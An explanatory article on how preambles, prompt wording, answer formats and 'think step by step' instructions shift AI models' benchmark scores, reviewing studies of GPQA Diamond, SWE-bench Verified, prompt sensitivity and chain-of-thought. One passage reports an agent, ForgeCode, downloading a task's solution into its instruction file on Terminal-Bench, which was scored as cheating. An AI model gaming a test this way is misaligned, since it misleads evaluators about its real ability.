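# How Instructions Given Before a Test Change the Benchmark Scores of AI Models

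## What comes before the questions in a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outsiders rely on them to compare models and follow progress. Evaluators rarely give a language model a benchmark question alone. They put text around it, such as an instruction on how to format the answer, advice to reason first, a few solved examples, or the much longer prompts of a program that lets the model run commands on a computer. This added text is the *preamble*.

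Preambles differ from one evaluator to the next, which raises four practical questions. How many points does each kind of preamble add to or subtract from the scores of models from 2025 and 2026? When a score goes up, did the model already have the ability, or did the added text supply part of it? Can two scores obtained under different preambles support a ranking of two models? What should evaluators hold fixed, vary and publish so that readers can answer the first three? The answers depend on how an evaluation works, which is easiest to follow in one simple benchmark and one elaborate one.

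### A multiple-choice question

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing yields 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes them as the hardest part of a pool of 448 questions that domain experts wrote to be difficult to answer by searching the web. GPQA Diamond includes only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

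The evaluator's software assembles a prompt for each of these questions. The prompt may open with a *system prompt*, a block of text ahead of the conversation that sets the model's general role. The task instruction follows, then any solved examples, and then the question with its options. A test with no solved examples is *zero-shot*, and a test with a few is *few-shot*.

Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, compared the GPQA Diamond prompts in four popular software libraries and found that no two matched. The prompt in OpenAI's simple-evals requires a final line of the form "Answer: $LETTER" and includes the sentence "Think step by step before answering." Groq's openbench uses the same wording without that sentence. EleutherAI's library ends the prompt with "Let's think step by step", while the code that OpenAI released with its gpt-oss models only requires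 a letter. Openbench always includes the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", EleutherAI's library has no system prompt, and simple-evals varies it by model. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, ranges from 0 to 1.

The model may then write out its reasoning before giving its final answer. This written reasoning is called a *chain of thought*. *A Survey on Prompting Techniques in LLMs* (2023) treats it as something a prompt has to elicit, which was true of most models at the time. Developers train *reasoning models* to reason at length before answering, even if the prompt doesn't ask for it.

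Next, a program extracts the answer from that text. It usually uses a search pattern to find a letter after a marker such as "Answer:", then compares the letter with the answer key. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A correct answer in an unexpected format can be marked wrong unless the evaluator has adjusted the pattern to catch such cases. The score is the average over the 198 questions. Evaluators often repeat the whole test and average the results. Epoch AI says GPQA Diamond is usually run 8 to 32 times.

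### A coding task

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the *issues* of 12 open-source Python projects, which are bug reports and feature requests that users file on the code-hosting site GitHub. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the original benchmark of 2,294 tasks, and the best model at the time solved 1.96% of them. In 2024, OpenAI and a team of software engineers selected the 500 that they judged clear and solvable. By February 2026, the top score on these 500 was 80.9%.

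One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that it ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds. The model receives this complaint and a copy of the project from just before the developers fixed the problem, and must find and change the relevant code.

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command by itself. A *scaffold*, or harness, is a program that supplies the prompts and tools, carries out the commands the model writes, adds the results to the conversation and decides when to stop. The model and its scaffold together form an *agent*, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent measures both. Scaffolds can be small. According to Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), the core loop of mini-SWE-agent is 100 lines long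 and offers a single tool, a command line. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in this scaffold when they want to compare the models themselves.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page that documents the organization's own runs, lists the contents of its prompt: the issue, the repository, the available tools, the model's budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and an instruction not to modify the tests. The instruction is there for fairness, because the project's own tests decide the result and a model that sensibly renames a method while tidying the code could fail them. After every turn, the scaffold also sends the model a count of its remaining tokens, so the preamble in an agent test continues while the model works.

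Runs vary widely in length. In a typical run that Anthropic published from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model looked through the repository, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, edited the source code, reran the script to check the repair, and submitted after 12 steps. Other tasks took more than 100 steps.

The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never saw. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other checks that everything else still works. The model earns 1 only if every test passes, and the benchmark score is again an average. These tests can reject a working fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the tests for the pyreverse task import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI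 had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of these flaws and because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

### Five kinds of preamble

The text around these two tasks falls into five kinds, though not every evaluation has all of them.

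| Kind | Function | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Format instructions | Fix the form of the answer so that a program can read it | "Express your final answer as the corresponding option" |
| Strategy instructions | Tell the model how to go about the task, without facts needed for the answer | "Think step by step before answering." |
| Worked guidance | Supplies solved examples, notes or written procedures | Q: A car covers 120 km in 2 hours. How fast is it? A: 120 ÷ 2 = 60 km/h. |
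| Prompt addenda | Add advice for one particular test to its standard prompt | "You should use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times." |
| Scaffold prompts | Describe the tools, limits and rules under which an agent works | Do not modify the tests. |

The car example is invented, and the line about tests paraphrases Epoch AI's coding prompt. The quoted samples are real.

The wording of a text does not always show which kind it is. The sentence about using tools more than 100 times could be read as a strategy instruction, but it counts as a prompt addendum because Anthropic added it to the SWE-bench Verified prompt when it reported a score of 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In the same announcement, Anthropic disclosed an addendum for the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, written to address the model's known failures under the standard prompt. Role assignments are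 also a borderline case. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives "travel writer" as an example of a role and notes that such prompts may improve benchmark accuracy in some cases. Roles fit best with strategy instructions because they give no facts about the answer.

A *hint* contains part of the solution to one question, whereas a preamble serves a whole benchmark or a large group of its tasks, even when both occupy the same place in the prompt. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a worked solution the prompt revealed. In one version they showed the first tenth, then the first two tenths, and so on; in another they showed the whole solution with a share of its words blanked out. Accuracy rose smoothly with the share revealed. On a set of grade-school math problems, one family of models scored near zero until training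 reached about 10²² computing operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models with roughly a thousandth of that training scored above 7%. The paper treats each level of hint as a separate, easier benchmark, and this seems the right way to regard any score earned with hints.

In coding, the line is harder to draw because of tests like the one for `get_annotation`. Several benchmarks now disclose the names that their hidden tests require, which is fair, but disclosures can go much further. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compares two hints for a task that adds language-setting detection to the automation program Ansible. The short hint gives the new function's name, its file and the inputs it takes. The full hint is thirteen times as long and also names the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. The short hint saves the model from guessing an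 arbitrary name, but the full one also gives away design decisions that the task was supposed to test.

Under the rules of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a submitter who gives an agent information about specific tasks is cheating. The benchmark's team changed the score to zero on trials in which an agent named ForgeCode had downloaded a solution from the internet and copied it into its own instruction file.

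### The margin of error of a score

A score is an average over a limited number of questions, and another set of equally hard questions would have given a somewhat different average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. What evaluators want to know is the skill behind the answers, and the particular questions are a sample of it. For questions that earn 0 or 1, the standard error of the score is

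SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests.

If a model scores 60% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/198), or 3.5 percentage points. The margin is about ±7 points, so the model's true level could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. For a score of 77% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/500), or 1.9 points, and the margin is about ±4. That margin is probably too small, because the formula assumes independent questions and the 500 tasks come from only 12 projects. When Miller corrected for related questions, the standard error on one reading test tripled.

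Repeated runs narrow the margin only up to a point, because they reduce the uncertainty from chance in the model's answers but not the uncertainty from which questions are on the test. In an example from Miller, with questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, answering each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, answering four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Anthropic's 77.2%, an average over ten trials, is therefore more precise than a single run would be, but the uncertainty from using only 500 tasks remains.

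Suppose a new preamble raises a score on those 500 tasks from 77% to 79%, which is ten more solved tasks. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin on their difference would be about ±5 points, so the gain could easily be luck. Comparing the two preambles task by task on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty, but the model's answers still vary by chance, and in agent tests this variation is large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setup, and collected 60,000 attempts in all. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between runs. One of the stronger setups averaged 63.5% and ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%.

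Setting the temperature to 0 should in principle make a model's output repeatable, but it did not, because small numerical differences in the software and hardware that run the model can still change the output. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to try different solutions. The standard deviation between runs was around 1.5 points in many setups. With that much variation, a second run of the same setup will score at least two points higher than the first about one time in six.

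Scores on short tests also vary. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same.

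## How wording and answer format alone move scores

Changing a prompt's punctuation, replacing a word in the instruction with a synonym, or numbering the answer options instead of lettering them can change a model's score, even though none of these adds advice. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's score varies across prompts with the same meaning, and it is the baseline for judging whether advice helps. If rewordings that keep the meaning move a score by five points, an instruction that raises it by three may have helped only because it changed the wording.

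### Colons, capitals and synonyms

The best-known measurements are of models from 2023. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of each prompt. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts by varying the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", the spaces and line breaks between parts, the capitalization of labels and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten layouts and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median gap was 7.5 points, and gaps reached 76 points with the open model LLaMA-2-13B.

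Tiny changes caused some of these gaps. On one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. On another, putting the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case raised it from 61.4% to 71.4%. A layout that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. Large gaps remained even with larger models, more solved examples, or *instruction tuning* (training a model to follow written instructions). GPT-3.5 varied less than the open models. Its median gap over 320 layouts was 6.4 points, compared with 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B.

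In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had a language model paraphrase the instructions for tasks from existing benchmarks, then checked the results by hand and discarded the 10 to 16% that were wrong. That left more than 175 paraphrases per task on average. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million instances. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one model, flan-t5-large, by 28% on average, but raised the performance of the larger flan-t5-xl by 46%. Rankings also changed with the wording. On one task, two versions of the model Alpaca came last under one instruction and near the top under a paraphrase of it.

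The most extreme of these cases partly reflect luck. Each paraphrase's score came from only 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of up to ±10 points. The best and worst of 175 such scores would lie far apart even if all the paraphrases were equally good. A test across all the paraphrases, which is better evidence, found significant differences in accuracy on 21 of the 25 tasks in that analysis. Both groups concluded that evaluators should report results from several prompts.

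### How a neutral change affects a score

Wording and format affect scores partly because models tend to do better on layouts and phrasings that were common in their training text. *Instruction-tuned* models see many phrasings in training, but *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, cites evidence that they still do consistently worse on valid phrasings they weren't trained on. According to the review, standard instruction tuning raises the average score but leaves most of the variation between prompts.

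Scores also change when the scoring program fails to extract the model's answer. A new prompt can lead the model to write "I would go with the third option" when the program searches for "Answer: C", and a token limit can cut the model off before it answers. In late 2024, government AI institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and got different scores even though all three used eight solved examples. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that they traced the discrepancy to answer extraction and token limits. David Gringras, who wrote that post, had a similar problem in his own work, where a faulty search pattern produced a false gap of 48 points on one benchmark. The scores looked normal, and he found the error only by reading the raw answers.

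Even when the program extracts a correct answer properly, the answer may fail a strict comparison with the key. If the key has "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", exact-match scoring gives no credit, and a common method that counts shared words gives half. A prompt that elicits digits will then produce a higher score than one that elicits words, although both answers are correct.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from grading

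Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity earlier studies had attributed to models comes from how answers are graded. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and compared two scoring methods. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method was *log-likelihood scoring*, in which the model writes nothing and the software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The alternative was an *LLM judge*, a second language model that reads the written answer and decides whether it matches the answer key.

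On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with this method and half a point with the judge. Rankings of four open models were also more stable with the judge. The average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the conventional program already recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods were about equally stable.

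The objection probably applies to a good part of the older results too. Hua and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the model family in which Sclar and colleagues had found some of their largest gaps, and switching to the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. The scoring rule also mattered in Sclar's own data. When the output had to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least five points, against 11% when the rule picked the most probable option. Hua and colleagues count both rules as rigid, so even the 11% doesn't establish how sensitive the models themselves were. Their comparison also has a weakness, because the judge needs a written answer, and so on multiple-choice questions the switch changed how the model answered as well as how its answer was graded.

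Individual answers also changed more than the stable averages show. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the harder GPQA Diamond questions. On the rest, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others, and the average held steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

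Larger changes to the questions produce even more of these reversals under a lenient judge. For *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) generated about 20 rewordings of each problem and gave them to eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. One GSM8K problem is to find the total thickness of four books on a shelf. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved the original and the versions that were phrased politely or set in an artist's studio. When a rewording split the problem into smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information.

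Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as written, but only 38.2% when it also had to get every rewording right. Its average score may have hardly moved, because a model that failed a random 5% of wordings would get 20 out of 20 right only 36% of the time. Language models also wrote and checked the rewordings, and Thakur and colleagues did not compare those checks with human judgment, so some rewordings may have changed the problem. Still, a model whose answer to a problem changes with the wording has a less secure grasp of it than a score of 93.4% suggests.

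### Asking the same question a hundred times

Most evaluations ask each question once or a few times per prompt, so it is hard to tell a real effect on one question from chance. In a 2025 Wharton School report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini every GPQA Diamond question 100 times under each of several prompts. Two of the prompts differed only in tone, with one beginning "Please answer the following question" and the other "I order you to answer the following question".

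Whether the prompt was worded politely changed GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 trials of each wording, chance alone would rarely produce a difference above 14 points. But politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the effects balanced out over the whole benchmark. A user who tries both wordings on one problem could easily infer a general rule that doesn't hold. Removing the instruction on how to format the answer, however, lowered the overall scores.

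When evaluators ask a model the same question many times, they must also decide how many correct answers count as a pass. The Wharton group compared three standards: a correct answer on all 100 trials, a high rate that allows for human-level error, and a simple majority. The models performed clearly better than chance under the majority standard, but the report describes most conditions as barely better than random guessing under the strictest one.

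The second standard is strict, since a guesser has a 25% chance of getting a four-option question right once but practically no chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. The right standard depends on the use. A majority of correct answers is enough if someone can ask the model several times and take the most common answer, while a program that acts on a single answer needs something closer to the strict standard. A published score that averages over trials doesn't exactly fit either case.

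### Multiple choice and open-ended answers

A larger change of format removes the answer options and asks the model to write a reply. Gringras (2026) came to examine this change in *Safety Under Scaffolding* while studying whether scaffolds make models less safe. He collected 62,808 runs from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and analyzed 60,112 of them after exclusions. The models answered items from four safety benchmarks directly and inside three scaffolds. A scaffold with a loop of reasoning and tool use lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, as did one with a critic that reviews the first answer. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and merges the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points.

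Gringras traced much of that drop to a change in format. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the options, so the separate calls received an open-ended question. On a sample from two of the benchmarks, restoring the options recovered 40 to 91% of the loss for four models but none for a fifth, Llama 4 Maverick.

He then tested format directly by having five models answer 220 matched items in both forms, for 4,400 runs. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for the first three benchmarks and the percentage of correct answers for the two controls.

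| Benchmark | Subject | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall (control) | Facts about AI models | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

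The earlier post reported a 16.2-point gap for BBQ, which the revised paper replaces with 4.8. Even with the lower figure, the format gaps on all three safety benchmarks are several times larger than the average effect of the two scaffolds that kept the question whole.

Part of each gap may come from grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice letters while an LLM judge scored the written replies. A generally lenient judge should also have raised scores on the controls, MMLU and factual recall, but neither score rose. This makes general leniency an unlikely explanation, but the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on some of them. The factual-recall result is also weak evidence, since it comes from ten items and its confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

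The opposite signs make sense if answer options help models on knowledge tests but encourage flattery on sycophancy tests. On a knowledge test, a model can use the options to recognize the right answer or eliminate wrong ones. Some MMLU questions also refer to their options and make little sense without them; leaving out three such items shrank the gap in the direct runs from 8.8 points to 6.0. On a sycophancy test, the options show the model a flattering answer that it would have to produce itself in the open-ended form. Gringras suggests this explanation but did not test it. The effect also varied across models. GPT-5.2 did best on sycophancy in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6, but in open-ended form Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%.

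### Sensitivity in models from 2025 and 2026

Recent reasoning models are much less sensitive to the wording of instructions than the models of 2023. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. One asked only for the answer, one assigned an expert role and a detailed method, and one demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Statistical tests showed that any real differences between prompts were smaller than two points for these two models.

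Scores that close to 100% have little room to move, but the scores of two weaker models in the study had room and still moved little. One, a small model based on DeepSeek-R1, scored between 56.6% and 57.9% on the 1,037 questions, a range hardly wider than that of the models near 100%. The other looked highly sensitive at first because it scored between 53% and 70% on a separate test of 77 questions, but its range shrank to 1.5 points on the larger set. Some other reports of prompt sensitivity are probably also due to chance variation in small samples.

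*CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, supports the same conclusion with a stricter measure. It counts a problem as solved only if the model gets both of two equivalent versions right. By this measure, GPT-5.5 scores just 0.76% lower, in relative terms, than it does on the original wording. The drops are larger for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Messy input still lowers scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop within each type of change. For Claude Opus 4.5, the drop was 0.4 points for paraphrases, 1.9 for extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt, and 6.5 for changes inside the text, such as typos and split words. Some small open models remained as fragile as their predecessors. Llama 3.1 8B dropped 21.6 points with the added characters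 around the prompt.

GPT-5 lost 5.7 points to paraphrases in the same study, which seems to conflict with its steadiness on the law test. The setups differed in two ways. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and reworded the questions, whereas Ku changed only the instructions around them. More reasoning may explain some of the difference, but Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

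## Instructions on how to think

"Think step by step" is the best-known strategy instruction. It gives no information about the questions, yet in 2022 it raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, a far larger change than rewording usually produces. By 2025 it changed the scores of reasoning models by only about three points, and one model's score fell. The decline follows from how written steps help a model.

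### Why written steps raise accuracy

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, and each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has written. If the answer has to come first, the model must do the whole calculation before writing anything. If it writes intermediate results first, later tokens can build on them.

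*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a word problem. The question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model gave only a number, it answered 27. When it wrote out its steps, it calculated 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Writing out the steps put the result of the subtraction in the text before the model needed it for the addition.

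Researchers got Google's largest PaLM model to reason in steps by showing it eight solved examples that included the reasoning. This raised its score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%.

They also tested two other explanations for the gain. To test whether the model only needed more tokens, and so more computation, before it answered, they had it write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. It did about as well as with no steps. To test whether the steps only reminded the model of relevant knowledge, they had it give its reasoning after the answer, and the score again stayed near the baseline. So the gain seems to depend on what the steps contain and on their coming before the answer.

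The model also has to be able to write good reasoning steps. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they wrote none. On problems that take a single step, even the large models gained little or lost points.

### One sentence in place of solved examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got models to write out their reasoning without giving them any examples. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. Then they sent the whole text back with a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a number their program could read. With text-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. PaLM gained about 41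 points on MultiArith and about 31 on GSM8K.

The same sentence also helped with date puzzles and with tracking shuffled objects. Kojima and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had a general reasoning ability that ordinary prompts left unused. Their comparison of 16 phrases on MultiArith is consistent with this, because only phrases that encouraged reasoning helped. The table shows some of these 16 phrases.

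| Text at the start of the answer | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| No added phrase | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

Some gains in the study did not come from reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with the instruction. But 12.7% is far below what guessing would score, which suggests that the model often failed to give a readable yes or no. When the researchers ended both prompts with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the instruction and 52.3% with it. The gain on MultiArith remained almost as large after the same change.

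On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the instruction lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. Without the instruction, the model chose the expected answer, a child's room. With it, the model wrote that a child's room is usually in a house, and chose "house". On other questions, it gave reasons for several options and did not choose one.

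### Phrases found by automatic search

"Let's think" scores 21 points below "Let's think step by step", so some untried phrase might score higher still. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes APE, a program that searches for such phrases automatically. The phrase the paper reports for reasoning tasks begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and goes on to mention being sure of the right answer. It raised text-davinci-002's score from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith and from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K. In 2023, another automatic search, by Yang and colleagues, produced the more famous "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which people soon copied into prompts for quite different tasks, such as summarizing research abstracts.

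These improvements are small compared with the original gain, and part of any such improvement comes from picking the best of many candidates. Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, tested whether APE's phrase also worked on newer models. In early 2023, they gave six models 198 questions on common sense, science and medicine under ten prompts, and scored the answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with APE's phrase, 0.80 with "Let's think step by step" and 0.71 with no instruction. The margins of error were about ±0.07, so the test gives fairly good evidence that GPT-4 benefited from reasoning but doesn't show which phrase was better. Averaged over all six models, the three scores were 0.53, 0.51 and 0.49.

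### Gains concentrated in mathematics and logic

In *To CoT or not to CoT*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers from 110 papers. Step-by-step answers scored an average of 14.2 points higher on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 points higher on mathematics and 6.9 points higher on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8, although many researchers by 2024 expected written reasoning to help with almost any difficult question.

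They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. Scores on questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension rose little or not at all. Including solved examples in the prompt made little difference to which tasks benefited.

Models scored higher on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU when they wrote out steps, but the benefit came mostly from calculation. Sprague and colleagues sorted the items by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response, and items with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. The sign is a rough marker, and an item can fall in that group simply because the model calculated in its response.

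To find out which part of the work benefits, the researchers separated planning from execution. In one problem, Courtney counted 48 people at an event, and Kelly thinks this overstates the number by 20%. Planning means turning the text into an equation, 1.2 × n = 48, and execution means solving it to get 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a short program, then finish the problem by stating the answer at once, working through the plan step by step, or passing the program to software that ran it.

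A plan alone accounted for little of the gain on many datasets. Working through the plan step by step helped much more, and running it in software usually helped most. Written steps therefore seem mainly to help the model keep track of a calculation. That would explain why "think step by step" does so little for a question about where people are likely to keep an old toy, which requires no long calculation.

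### GPQA Diamond in 2025

In June 2025, the Wharton group that had tested polite and commanding prompts tested the step-by-step instruction on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions that mix knowledge with calculation. For *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models every question 25 times under each prompt. One prompt ended with "Think step by step," and another told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking.

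The five models without built-in reasoning all had higher average scores with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7, but GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. Responses to the step-by-step prompt took 35 to 600% longer, adding about 5 to 15 seconds.

The answers of some models also became less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse by this measure despite having the largest average gain. The average can rise while this share falls if written reasoning causes occasional mistakes on easy questions but corrects answers to some hard ones, because a single wrong answer removes a question from the share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on both measures.

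The average gains of 4 to 14 points overstate what a user would get by adding the instruction to an ordinary prompt, because they were measured against a baseline that told the models not to think. In a third condition, the models received the question with no advice and no required answer format, and in most cases they wrote out some reasoning anyway. Sprague and colleagues' baseline also asked for an immediate answer, so the same caution applies to the gains in their own tests.

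Even in this favorable comparison, the step-by-step prompt did little to help the three reasoning models. It raised the average score by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's share of perfect records fell by 13.1 points. Responses took 20 to 80% longer, which added 10 to 20 seconds.

### Models that reason without the instruction

The instruction once worked by getting a model to write steps it would otherwise have skipped. Reasoning models write these steps without being asked. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about processors for language models, recounts that OpenAI trained its o1 models to do this by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful outputs. These models try different strategies and recognize some of their own mistakes. By November 2026, every leading model reasoned this way.

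A reasoning model works through the problem even when told to give only the answer, because it reasons before writing the visible reply. This probably explains why the direct prompt lowered the reasoning models' scores so little in the Wharton test. It also fits the results on the law school admission test, where GPT-5 scored about the same whether it was given a detailed method or told to reply with a single letter. Telling such a model to think may then only make it repeat its steps in the reply, which takes extra time.

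Users and evaluators now mainly use a setting to control how much a model reasons. OpenAI's models accept effort levels from "none" to "max", and *Exstill* notes that Gemini 2.5's scores in competition mathematics, coding and science rise with its thinking budget. Although this setting is not part of the preamble, it can change a model's score even when the prompt is identical.

Researchers have published few direct tests of "think step by step" on models from 2026. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, instead examined how six recent models behave when they are not supposed to think. Switching off the thinking mode often did not stop them from reasoning. With the mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote at least one visible step of inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. An LLM judge identified these steps, and its verdicts matched those of five human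 annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

A strict instruction to give only the answer had more effect. In the five models whose thinking mode could be turned off completely, it raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from almost zero to about 40%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who adds "give only the final answer" to make grading easier may therefore unintentionally change how a model with its thinking mode off works out the answer, as well as the answer's format, and lower its accuracy.

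### Tasks on which reasoning lowers scores

More reasoning can also lower scores. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the individual characters of a text. With one solved example in the prompt, the open model Qwen3.6-27B got 89.9% right with thinking off and 81.9% with it on. With four examples, the scores were 95.2% and 88.6%. The scoring program read the answers reliably, so extraction errors don't explain the gap. The paper suggests that on tasks a model can already do almost perfectly, reasoning mostly makes the form of the answers vary more. For another open model, Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on the easiest tasks.

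A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, calls this kind of loss *overthinking*. Accuracy often rises as the reasoning gets longer, up to a point, and then falls. Models also tend to write too much about simple problems and too little about hard ones. An instruction to be thorough could make them write even more about the simple ones.

*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025), a review for life scientists, lists a larger loss, a 36.3% drop in accuracy for o1-preview on a set of cognitive tasks. The review doesn't give the starting score, so the figure is better evidence that large losses can happen than of their usual size.

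### Expert roles

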